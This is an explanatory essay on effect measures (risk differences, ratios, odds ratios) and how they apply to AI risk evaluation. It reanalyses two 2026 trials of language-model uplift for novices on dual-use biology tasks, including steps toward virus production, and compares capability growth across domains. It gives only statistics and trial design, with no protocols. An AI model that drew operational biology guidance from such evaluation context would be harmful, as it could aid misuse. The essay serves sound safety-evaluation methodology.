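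This reading assumes that neither exposure ever prevents the disease in anyone (monotonicity) and that the researcher has accounted for confounders of both exposures, which are factors, such as age, that affect both an exposure and the disease. Monotonicity is plausible for smoking and lung cancer but much less so for alcohol and stroke, since alcohol may protect some people and harm others. No data set can confirm it. VanderWeele and Knol give a stricter test that doesn't assume monotonicity, in which the risk with both exposures must exceed the sum of the two single-exposure risks, with no baseline added back. The Hammond data also pass this test, because 601.9 is well above 121.1 + 54.6.

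Finding no departure from additivity does not show that nobody needs both factors to fall ill. Suppose one person falls ill if exposed to either factor, and another falls ill only if exposed to both. Each factor alone makes one of them ill and both together make two ill, so the effects are exactly additive even though the second person needed both factors.

Siemiatycki and Thomas (1981), in *Biological models and statistical interactions*, also argued that passing the test doesn't reveal the biology. They used the multistage model of cancer, in which a cell turns malignant only after several changes. Suppose there are two changes and the risk is proportional to the product of their rates. If smoking doubles the rate of one change and asbestos triples the rate of the other, the risk with both is six times the baseline, so the effects multiply. If both exposures speed up the same change, one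 by 100% and the other by 200%, the risk is four times the baseline, so the effects add. The two substances don't have to come into contact in the body in either case, since a worker might smoke at 20 and handle asbestos at 50.

When the effects multiply in this example, the additive test correctly detects that some people needed both exposures, but it can't show how or when the exposures acted. Knol, Egger and colleagues (2009), in *When One Depends on the Other*, call the sufficient-cause model a deliberate abstraction from disease mechanisms, and suggest this may be one reason some researchers don't accept that the model requires an additive scale.

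### The case for ratios

Many epidemiologists learn to use ratios to judge whether an association is causal and differences to judge its impact. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* traces this rule to a single paper that Cornfield and colleagues published in 1959, during the dispute over cigarettes. Sceptics such as the statistician Joseph Berkson had pointed out that smokers died more often of a wide range of diseases, and thought it incredible that smoking caused them all. In one large study of American men, the association looked specific to lung cancer only on the relative scale. Smoking had a rate ratio of 10.7 for lung cancer and 1.7 for coronary artery disease, but it was associated with 363 extra coronary deaths per 100,000 person-years and only 94 extra deaths from lung cancer.

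Cornfield and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for using ratios. If a hidden trait fully explains the association between smoking and a disease, the trait must be more common among smokers than non-smokers by a ratio larger than the risk ratio. For example, a trait that explained a tenfold risk would have to be more than ten times as common among smokers. This argument counted heavily against the idea that some inherited trait explained lung cancer in smokers.

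Poole shows that a parallel rule holds for differences, which Cornfield and colleagues missed by one step of algebra. To explain an association fully, a trait's prevalence must differ between the groups by more than the risk does. One study had found that 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers very often felt like smashing things. That ratio of 2.6 was too small to explain smokers' higher risk of lung cancer but large enough to explain their higher risk of coronary disease. The difference of 1.2 percentage points, however, was slightly too small to explain the 1.3-point difference in coronary deaths among the American men. The margin is narrow, and the prevalences rest on only 25 bad-tempered people. Still, for bad temper to come close to explaining the gap, nearly every man who had it would have had to die of heart disease within four years. Poole conjectures that neglecting this check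 delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease. The US Surgeon General did not say so without qualification until 1979.

Cornfield and colleagues also noted that false positives distort the ratio but barely affect the difference. They counted this in favour of the ratio, and Poole finds it hard to understand why. Poole's example uses true risks of 1% and 2%, the same as in domain A. If 2% of the people without the outcome are wrongly recorded as having it, the risks appear to be 2.98% and 3.96%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.3, while the difference falls only from 1 percentage point to 0.98. An AI evaluation whose grader passed 2% of failed attempts would distort the ratio in the same way.

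The more persuasive argument for ratios concerns transport, which means using a result from one population to predict the effect in another. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a stroke from 20% to 10% in a trial, and a doctor wants to know what it will do for patients whose risk is 4%. The risk ratio of 0.5 predicts a risk of 2%. The risk difference of 10 points predicts −6%, which is impossible. The difference has to shrink as the baseline risk approaches zero, but the ratio can stay the same. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) states the general principle that if an effect varies less between populations on one scale, that scale is preferable for transport.

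A shrinking baseline also led some malaria researchers to dispute that the absolute scale is always best for public health. *Etramp5 as a useful serological marker in children* assessed a mass treatment campaign by comparing how many children had antibodies to various malaria proteins. The largest absolute effect was for the protein to which most children already had antibodies. An elimination programme aims to reduce the disease to zero, and as the disease becomes rare, absolute effects shrink even if the campaign works as well as before.

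### Whether ratios really vary less

Surveys of medical research seem to support the claim that ratios are more stable. Statisticians often test whether the trials in a meta-analysis share one effect, and they reject that hypothesis more often for risk differences than for ratios. Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele argue in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?* that this may reflect the tests' power, which is their chance of detecting real variation between trials.

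Shrier and colleagues simulate two populations with 75 people in each treatment group. The treatment leaves the remission rate at 20.6% in one population and raises it from 27% to 46% in the other, so its effect varies on any scale. But the test detects this variation 47% of the time with risk differences and 35% of the time with odds ratios. Others had taken these rejection rates as evidence that risk differences vary more. With other numbers, the odds ratio test has more power. Shrier and colleagues conclude that the claim about risk differences is "at best, tentative".

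Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk*, revisited the question using 64,929 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews. They mainly compared I², the percentage of the variation between studies due to real differences in effect rather than sampling error. I² was higher for the risk difference than for ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses and lower in about 10% to 15%. Where variation was measurable, I² was most often near 70% for differences and near 50% for ratios.

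This pattern is consistent across a very large sample, but it doesn't answer the objection about power. I² is usually calculated from the same statistic as the test, so a scale on which the test is more sensitive will also tend to have a higher I². Zhao and colleagues also compared the spread of effects with their average size. This measure avoids the problem and gave the same ordering, but it becomes erratic when the average effect is close to zero. They offer their findings only as supporting evidence.

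Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) accepted the point about power but objected that Poole, Shrier and VanderWeele had left out theoretical reasons to expect the odds ratio to vary less. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, replied that such arguments establish a different property, called variation independence, which means that the baseline risk doesn't limit the values the odds ratio can take. An odds ratio of 2 is possible at any baseline strictly between 0% and 100%, while a risk difference of 5 percentage points is impossible at a baseline of 97%. This makes the odds ratio convenient for modelling, but it doesn't imply that the odds ratio will actually be the same everywhere.

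Sheps's point about counting the living or the dead makes the general form of the claim even harder to defend. If the ratio of deaths is the same at two different baselines, the ratio of survivors must differ, so anyone who expects "the ratio" to carry over needs a reason for choosing deaths or survivors.

In *The Choice of Effect Measure for Binary Outcomes*, Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016) look to a treatment's effect on individuals for a reason to prefer one scale. Suppose a drug saves half the people who would otherwise have had a stroke and never causes one. A 20% risk falls to 10% and a 4% risk falls to 2%, so the ordinary risk ratio is 0.5 at both baselines. Now suppose a drug gives a rash to 2% of the people who would otherwise not have had one, and never prevents a rash. A 1% risk rises to 2.98% and a 10% risk rises to 11.8%. The ordinary risk ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.2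 between these baselines, while the survival ratio, which compares the chances of having no rash, stays at 0.98. Under these assumptions, the ordinary risk ratio suits treatments that prevent an outcome, and the survival ratio suits those that cause it.

### Estimating on one scale and deciding on another

The two sides can agree on a procedure, since analysts can use one measure to apply a result to a new setting and another to make the decision. An analyst can estimate the effect on the scale that seems most stable, find the baseline risk where the decision applies, and convert the result into an absolute risk. According to Thompson and Zhao, researchers following the STROBE guideline for observational studies should consider this kind of conversion, over a meaningful period of time.

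Suppose several studies put a risk ratio at 2, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.7. In a town where the baseline risk is 8%, the exposure adds 8 percentage points (range 4 to 13.6). In a town where the baseline is 0.5%, it adds 0.5 points (range 0.25 to 0.85). The ratio is the same in both towns, but a health department with funds for only one should choose the first. The calculation should also include uncertainty about the baseline. If the second town's baseline could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, the added risk could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.7 points.

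The weakness of this procedure is that its result depends on which measure is assumed to be constant. At a baseline of 10%, the effect in domain A becomes 0.9 added percentage points if the survival ratio is constant and 10 if the risk ratio is. Unless there is good evidence that one measure is constant, it makes sense to convert the effect under several assumptions and see whether the decision changes.

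### What to report

Readers can make these conversions only if a study publishes enough numbers. Recommendations that Knol and VanderWeele published in 2012, and which VanderWeele and Knol repeat, ask for four things:

- the risk or effect for every combination of the two factors, compared with a single reference group
- the effect of each factor within each level of the other
- measures of interaction on both scales, with confidence intervals and P values
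- the confounders adjusted for, and whether the adjustment covers one factor or both

The single reference group matters because many papers use a separate one for each subgroup, which can mislead readers. In the Hilt data, separate groups give a risk ratio for asbestos of 6.09 among non-smokers and 4.74 among smokers, so a reader might think that non-smokers exposed to asbestos were in the most danger. Compared with people who had neither exposure, the ratios are 6.09 for asbestos only, 8.64 for smoking only and 40.91 for both. Readers can calculate the interaction on either scale from these three ratios, though publishing the risks themselves is better still.

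Kowall and colleagues note that *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* and CONSORT, the corresponding guideline for randomised trials, both ask for absolute and relative measures. STROBE also warns that researchers are too ready to search for subgroup effects when the overall result shows little, though it says that checking a few subgroups chosen in advance can be useful. An AI developer that tests many domains has many opportunities to find one where the effect looks unusual by chance.

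Few studies have met these standards. Knol and colleagues examined 225 studies from leading medical and epidemiological journals, of which 138 addressed interaction. Only 15 of those 138, or 11%, reported the separate effects together with the joint effect or a product term, which is the minimum for judging both scales. Another 25 gave no data beyond a P value or a statement about significance. None reported the RERI. Epidemiology journals did about as badly as the others, with 6 adequate papers out of 50. (VanderWeele and Knol describe this survey as covering 75 studies, but the original covered 225.)

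The survey covers papers from 2001 to 2007, so it predates most of the advice. But *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a 2022 review of 52 randomised trials in prominent medical journals, found that reporting effect modification only on the relative scale was still common. About two-thirds of those trials had a statistician among their authors.

### What has to hold for AI risk

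For AI, the scarce resource might be evaluators' time or the effort of building safeguards. A developer that could easily protect every domain equally well would not need to rank them. If it has to choose, the allocation argument applies only when each unit of effort reaches the same number of attempts in every domain and each prevented success avoids the same amount of harm. The newer model adds five times as many successes per attempt in domain B as in domain A. If effort reaches equally many attempts in both, starting with B is right only if a success there does more than a fifth as much harm as one in A.

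Harm must also rise in proportion to the number of successes. This condition fails if the first success does nearly all the damage, for example because others can copy it. The relevant quantity is then the probability of at least one success. With 100 independent attempts in each domain, the newer model raises that probability from 63% to 87% in A. In B it was already above 99.99%, so the newer model barely changes it, and A becomes the domain to protect. The decision still uses an absolute difference, but in the probability of at least one success instead of the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

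Random assignment of AI access matters because the risk difference has to be an effect of access, not of the kind of people who choose to use AI. The context doesn't have to be randomly assigned if the only aim is to decide where to act. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a trial that randomly assigned housing to homeless adults to see whether it kept them out of hospital. If housing helped those with jobs more, the city could give them priority, but it couldn't conclude that finding jobs for the others would make housing work better for them, because employment might only be a sign of better mental health. *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) gives the example of hair colour, which can predict how well a drug works because it is associated with a gene, although dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change the drug's effect. Likewise, if a model helped biology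 graduates most, a developer could direct safeguards at them without knowing whether their training was the reason.

The sufficient-cause argument is more restrictive because it needs two factors that the same person could receive for the same task. It therefore doesn't apply to a comparison of cybersecurity with biology, but it could apply to a trial that randomly assigned people a model, a training course, both or neither. Suppose the success rates were 1% with neither, 2% with the model alone, 10% with the course alone and 15% with both. If neither aid ever made anyone fail, at least 4% of people would succeed with both but not with either alone. Models do sometimes mislead capable users, however, and if the aids can cause failures, the minimum is 15 − 2 − 10, or 3%.

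The structure of a task suggests which effect measure will carry over from one group to another. If a model enables a fixed share of the people who would otherwise fail to succeed, the survival ratio (here, the ratio of failure rates with and without the model) is constant, and at low baselines the risk difference is nearly constant too. But many attacks have several stages that must all succeed. If the stages are independent and a model doubles the success rate at one of them, it doubles the success rate of the whole attack, however hard the other stages are. The risk ratio would then carry over between groups that differ only in their skill at those other stages. Only repeated human trials can establish whether uplift ratios are in fact stable.

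## Human uplift trials read on three scales

In February 2026, two research teams published trials of whether AI models help novices with biology. Both used models from mid-2025, including some of the same ones. One team set problems that people could solve at a computer and found a large gain, while the other ran its trial in a laboratory and found no significant gain. The apparent gap between these results depends partly on the scale used to compare them.

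### An odds ratio in the headline

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the control condition could search the internet but not use language models, while those in the other condition could also use several leading models. Ten participants, mostly without a science background, answered many shorter questions and alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 could program, and most did one long task in one condition.

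Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. In the body of the paper, they label this an odds-ratio interval and add that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5. If 4.16 were a risk ratio, accuracy would have reached 21%. It fits well as an odds ratio, because multiplying the starting odds of 0.05/0.95 by 4.16 gives odds equivalent to a probability of 18%.

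With the baseline held at 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%. That is a gain of between 7 and 22 percentage points, or a risk ratio between 2.4 and 5.3. The effect is still large, and reading the headline odds ratio of 4.16 as a risk ratio overstates it by only about a fifth, because correct answers were rare without models. The same mistake would produce a much larger error on an easier task. From a baseline of 30%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives an accuracy of 64%, while a risk ratio of 4.16 gives an impossible 125%.

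Other researchers have repeated the number without its label. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes novices with models as "4.16 times more accurate". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which also reports a trial in four domains, lists the result as a 4.16× accuracy uplift.

### Four tasks, two rankings

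Zhang and colleagues also give mean scores for individual tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) consist of multiple-answer questions about laboratory work. ABC-Bench Fragment is a coding task, and Long-Form Virology is a long design problem in several parts. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the figures in the last three columns of the table, which are calculated from the mean scores.

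| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| ABC-Bench Fragment | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Models helped more on VCT than on HPCT by ratio (5.4 against 4.0) and odds ratio, but less by difference (23 points against 31). Wrong answers also fell by more on HPCT (34%) than on VCT (24%). In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues call the fourfold gain on HPCT "the most extreme case", although HPCT doesn't come first in any column. They later say, correctly, that Fragment has the largest difference, but its ratio is lower than VCT's.

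There are too few answers to establish either ranking of VCT and HPCT. Two people attempted each of the 60 VCT questions and 40 HPCT questions. If half of those attempts were in each condition and all the answers were independent, the gain on HPCT would be 8 points larger than the gain on VCT (95% interval −14 to 30), and the VCT ratio would be 1.4 times the HPCT ratio (95% interval 0.3 to 6.3). The first interval would need about 7 times as many answers to exclude zero, and the second about 24 times as many to exclude 1. The same ten people gave all these answers, so the true uncertainty could well be greater.

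The Fragment result comes from about 15 people. Its two scores equal 7/9 and 1/6, so seven of nine people may have passed with models and one of six without. If so, the 95% interval would run from about 10 to 82 points for the difference and from about 0.75 to 29 for the ratio.

Long-Form Virology is unusual because Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key research paper, which they suggest left the models with less to add. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the last part. Participants could earn partial credit, so a score of 58% isn't a probability, and an odds ratio calculated from such scores has no clear meaning.

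### When few people succeed

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together represent the steps of building a virus, using non-pathogenic materials. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

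Hong and colleagues report the differences, the risk ratios and their intervals. Where a success rate below isn't in their text, it is calculated from the difference and the risk ratio, since the baseline rate equals the difference divided by (risk ratio − 1). The odds ratios are calculated from the success rates.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
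|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 1.30 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 1.79 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.82 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 1.65 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 1.65 |
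| Core workflow | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.78 |

The ranking depends on the scale here too. Cell culture shows the largest gain in percentage points and in odds, but RNA quantification has the largest risk ratio. None of these effects is statistically significant.

When successes are rare, the difference between success rates is more precise and the ratio is less precise. The interval for the difference is 30 points wide for cell culture and 17 points wide for the workflow, where successes are rarer. The top of the interval for the ratio is 1.7 times the bottom for cell culture and 11 times the bottom for the workflow. This is because, in a group of n people with success rate p, the variance of the observed success rate is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as p approaches zero. The variance of its logarithm, which determines the precision of the ratio, is about (1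 − p)/(np), which grows without limit.

Hong and colleagues calculated the interval for the difference using Newcombe's method, which first finds an interval for each group separately. The success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0% to 12.6% with models, and from 2.8% to 14.5% without them. The method then combines the distances from the observed rates to these limits by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the upper limit of the difference, the distances are 7.4 points (from 5.2% up to 12.6%) and 3.7 points (from 6.6% down to 2.8%), which combine to 8.3 points. Adding this to the observed difference of −1.4 points gives an upper limit of 6.9 points.

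The trial can therefore rule out some effects on one scale but not on the other. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that models would raise completion of the workflow from 18.8% to 40.4%, a difference of 21.6 percentage points or a risk ratio of 2.15. The results rule out that difference but not that ratio. In a survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, and the results also rule out their difference of 15 points but not their ratio of 2.25.

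The contrast would be starker if nobody in either group had completed the workflow. The interval for the difference would run from about −4.8 to 4.8 percentage points, but the data would not exclude any ratio. An upper limit of a few points is too loose for very rare harms, because it would allow a rise from 0.1% to 2%, which is 20 times as many successes.

The trial was underpowered for detecting ratios but not for detecting the difference Hong and colleagues had planned for, although they describe it as underpowered because so few people succeeded. From the observed baseline of 6.6%, a gain of 21.6 points would raise success to 28%, which a trial of this size would detect more than 90% of the time. A risk ratio of 2.15 would raise success to only 14%, which the trial would detect less than half the time. Hong and colleagues state power in odds ratios, with 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and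 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Their prespecified main outcome was a difference in proportions, so the paper uses all three scales.

The trial came closest to a positive finding in cell culture (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025), but leaving people out after randomisation can make the groups less comparable. Neither result meets the significance level of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer 0.05 with lenient corrections for multiple tests, because they think missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. At 95% power, a test at 0.005 requires about 50% more participants than one at 0.05.

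Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a model that works in log odds, then converted the result to a risk ratio. For a "typical" task, they estimate a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and conclude that the average effect is probably modest. Its size in percentage points depends on the baseline. A ratio of 1.42 would add 3 points to the workflow's success rate but 23 points to cell culture's. It couldn't apply to micropipetting, where it would raise the success rate from 77.6% to an impossible 110%. Because the pooled ratio averages over very different baselines, it is a poor forecast for any particular task.

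People succeed at intermediate steps more often than at whole tasks, and the trial's evidence was more consistent for those steps. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Their analysis of how far participants progressed put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This suggests that evaluators should record partial progress whenever they expect few complete successes. Linking more progress to more harm would still require a separate argument, because someone can get further through a task without completing it.

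### The case for one uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift mainly by U, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. They argue that U is easy to understand, that it allows comparisons across tasks because it has no units, and that it becomes infinite when people can do nothing without AI, which signals a new capability. Anthropic uses the same ratio in its uplift trials.

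A statement that people do five times as well with AI is easy to read but also easy to misread, as the history of the 4.16 shows, and "five times more" can mean five times as much or six. U also doesn't show what level people reached. On VCT, novices had a U of 5.4 and reached 1.25 times the experts' score, while on HPCT they had a smaller U of 4.0 but reached 1.33 times the experts' score. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so neither comparison is quite fair to the experts. Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to publish the scores for each condition and their confidence intervals alongside U, which would let readers calculate the difference.

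U isn't comparable across tasks, even though it has no units, because its maximum depends on the baseline. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so U can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline. The highest possible U is about 20 for VCT, 1.8 for cell culture, 1.7 for Long-Form Virology and 1.3 for micropipetting. If more than 20% of people succeed at a task without AI, even a model that brought everyone to perfect performance would fall short of the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example.

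Vaccaro and colleagues would also allow U to be calculated from scores on subjective scales. Suppose judges mark plans from 1 to 10 and the average is 2 without AI and 4 with it. U is then 2. If the judges had marked the same plans from 0 to 9, the averages would be 1 and 3, and U would be 3, even though the plans are no better. A ratio is meaningful only if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured, which is true of success rates and tasks completed per hour but not of most rubrics.

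This problem affects much of the existing evidence. In an appendix, Vaccaro and colleagues list values of U from 0.94 to 2.5 for earlier trials, nearly all based on task scores or ratings. One value, 1.15, comes from a trial that rated accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and difficulty. That ratio depends on which of these criteria one includes and where each scale starts.

The difference between two average scores is less fragile. In the example it's 2 on both scales, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores removes the units. But it assumes that each step on the scale is an equal improvement, which may not be true of judges' marks. A safer measure is the probability that a randomly chosen plan made with AI gets a higher mark than one made without it. This depends only on the order of the marks, so no monotonic change of scale affects it. If plans would work once they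 reached a certain quality, the share that reach it is even more useful, because it is a probability of success.

The infinite value doesn't show that people were helped to do something previously impossible, because a control group can have no successes by chance. If none of 76 people in a control group succeed, the true success rate could still be nearly 5%. The infinite value is appealing because helping someone do what was previously impossible does seem different in kind from improving a skill they already have.

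If the true success rate is 1% both with and without AI, there's still a 25% chance, in a trial the size of the one by Hong and colleagues, that nobody succeeds in the control group and at least one person succeeds with AI. U would then be infinite, and the flag would go up even though the model has no effect. The chance of this result is about 24% in a trial with ten people per group and a true success rate of 5%.

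An infinite U doesn't distinguish a small effect from a large one either. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite whether 1% or 100% succeed with it. Statisticians often avoid division by zero by adding a small number to each count, but then the ratio depends on the number they add. For one success among 77 people against none among 76, adding half a success and half a failure to each group gives a ratio of 3.0, while adding a tenth of each gives 10.9. The difference between the two success rates, which needs no correction, is 1.3 percentage points.

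If nobody succeeds in either group, U is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Zhang and colleagues found that both groups scored zero on another ABC-Bench task. The difference between the groups is still defined, at zero, but with about 15 participants in total it is very weak evidence that the model gives no help.

A small baseline is nearly as much of a problem for the ratio as a baseline of zero. If four people instead of five had completed the workflow without models in the laboratory trial, the ratio would have been 0.99 instead of 0.79. If only one had, it would have been 3.9. Larger trials would help, but the required size grows quickly as the baseline shrinks. To detect a U of 5 with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, a trial needs about 50 people per group if the baseline is 6.6%, about 470 if it's 1%, and about 4,900 if it's 0.1%.

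Evaluators could test for a new capability without using U by checking whether the success rate with AI is convincingly above some low level, such as 1%, and the rate without AI is convincingly below it. This test would keep what is valuable about a flag, and a single lucky participant would rarely trigger it.

### Whether the ratios carry over

If uplift ratios were stable, evaluators could measure the ratio on one task and multiply it by another task's baseline to predict the score. A single ratio fits three of the tasks in the computer-based trial fairly well, but not Long-Form Virology. The average ratio for the three tasks is 4.7, and multiplying each control score by 4.7 gives 24% on VCT, 49% on HPCT and 78% on Fragment, compared with observed scores of 28%, 41% and 78%. Adding the average difference of 38 points to each control score is much less accurate, giving 43%, 49% and 55%.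 On Long-Form Virology, multiplying by 4.7 gives a score of over 270%.

Even the agreement among the three tasks is weak evidence. Each ratio has a wide interval, from about 1.7 to 17 for VCT and 1.5 to 11 for HPCT under the same assumptions as before. Zhang and colleagues also highlighted these tasks partly because their gaps were large. Their overall odds ratio of 4.16 is lower than that of any of the three, which suggests that models helped less on some of the other tasks.

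The laboratory results fit almost any pattern. A constant risk ratio of 1.2 lies within every interval in the table, and so does a constant gain of 5 points.

The laboratory trial does cast doubt on the argument that ratios carry over because the stages of an attack are independent. In the control group, the success rates for the three tasks in the core workflow multiply to 1.2%, and 6.6% of people completed all three. The stages were clearly not independent. This was partly by design, because participants had to make progress in cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Probably some participants were also simply more capable than others. With models, the observed success rates were higher in two of the three tasks and lower for the workflow as a whole, so ratios for single tasks did not carry through to the final result. (With nine completions in total, that could be chance.)

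Neither trial supports applying a risk ratio from computer-based problems to laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from the two trials that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is reasonable on the relative scale, since the risk ratio was about 3.5 in the computer-based trial and the pooled laboratory estimate is 1.42, although the intervals overlap slightly. The contrast is less clear in percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 12 points in the computer-based trial, while success rose by 13.6 points in cell culture and by an average of 5 points across the five laboratory tasks.

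Uplift also depends on the users. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25%, but the best model scored 49% alone. A novice who had copied that model's answers would have scored nearly twice as high, so the uplift ratio could rise without any new model as people learn when to rely on AI. In the laboratory trial, model errors also limited uplift. The models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, and people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

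Hong and colleagues looked for groups of people who benefited more than others in cell culture and found none. But they tested this only with ratios of odds ratios, and the intervals were wide. For prior experience with language models, for example, the estimate was 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16. The result doesn't show that models add the same number of successes in every group, or even that the odds ratio is the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users, and the present evidence supports treating the trial's uplift ratio the same way.

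### Comparing results across trials

Uplift ratios from different trials are comparable only if the control groups had similar tools. If a control group used an older AI model, both models could be helping novices a great deal even if the trial found, with high precision, no difference between the groups.

Summaries of the field can also mix different measures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists the findings of human trials from 2023 to 2026 in a single column. Some entries are ratios of average scores, one is the odds ratio of 4.16, and others are only statements that the effect wasn't significant. Readers can't convert these entries to a common scale without each group's success rate and size.

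## Comparing growth over time across domains

Claims that AI is advancing faster in one domain than in another rest mostly on automated tests, because human uplift trials are too slow to keep up with new models. In automated tests, models attempt a fixed set of tasks on their own. Analysts report progress on these tests as percentage scores, log odds or time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a stated probability.

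### Scores near 0% and 100%

According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. On hour-long software tasks, it rose from below 5% to more than 40% in two years. If these figures were exact, cybersecurity gained more percentage points (41 against 35), but software grew by a larger factor (8 against 5.6) and gained more in log odds (2.5 against 2.3). The figures are too rough to establish any of these rankings. For example, if cybersecurity started at 6%, which is also under 9%, and the other figures stayed the same, it grew faster than software on all three scales.

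Percentage points make progress look slow near both ends of the scale. If a model starts with a score of 1% and its log odds of success rise by 1 every year, its score rises slowly at first, faster around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% | 36% | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Gain in points | | 1.7 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 19 | 24 | 20 | 11 | 5 |
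| Ratio to previous year | | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Progress measured in percentage points speeds up until year 5 and then slows down, while progress measured as a ratio slows throughout. Two domains could follow this path a few years apart, and an analyst who compared them in any single year would conclude that one was growing faster.

Log odds remove this distortion but are very sensitive to small errors near 0% and 100%. On a test with 100 questions, going from one correct answer to two raises the log odds by 0.70, while going from 50 to 51 raises them by 0.04. At 0% and 100% the log odds are infinite. If the answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions, a perfect model scores 98%, so its log odds can't exceed 3.9. Guessing causes a similar problem at low scores, since a model that knows nothing gets about 25% on questions with four options.

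### A small risk that doubles

Suppose the success rate in domain X starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, while the rate in domain Y starts at 10% and gains 5 percentage points every year. The last column of the table shows X's success rate if its odds, rather than the rate itself, doubled every year.

| Year | X | X's gain that year | Y | X if its odds double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | | 10% | 0.1% |
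| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 15% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.4 points | 25% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 1.6 points | 35% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 6.4% | 3.2 points | 40% | 6.0% |
| 7 | 12.8% | 6.4 points | 45% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 51.2% | 25.6 points | 55% | 33.9% |
| 10 | 102.4% (impossible) | | 60% | 50.6% |

By ratio, X grows faster than Y from the first year (2 against 1.5). In percentage points, X gains less than Y each year until year 7, when it gains 6.4 points. Someone who tracked only percentage points would call X the slower domain for six years, and X would have reached 12.8% by the time the ranking changed. Someone who tracked ratios could see three doublings by year 3, when X was still at 0.8%. If safeguards take three years to build, work begun in year 3 would finish in year 6, with X at 6.4%. Work begun in year 7, when the percentage-point ranking changes, would finish in year 10, when even the slower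 path in the last column has passed 50%.

The ratio gives the earlier warning because it stays constant in X, so its past values predict its future ones. One doubling does not establish this pattern. A domain that gained 0.1 percentage points every year would also go from 0.1% to 0.2% in the first year, but would reach only 0.8% by year 7.

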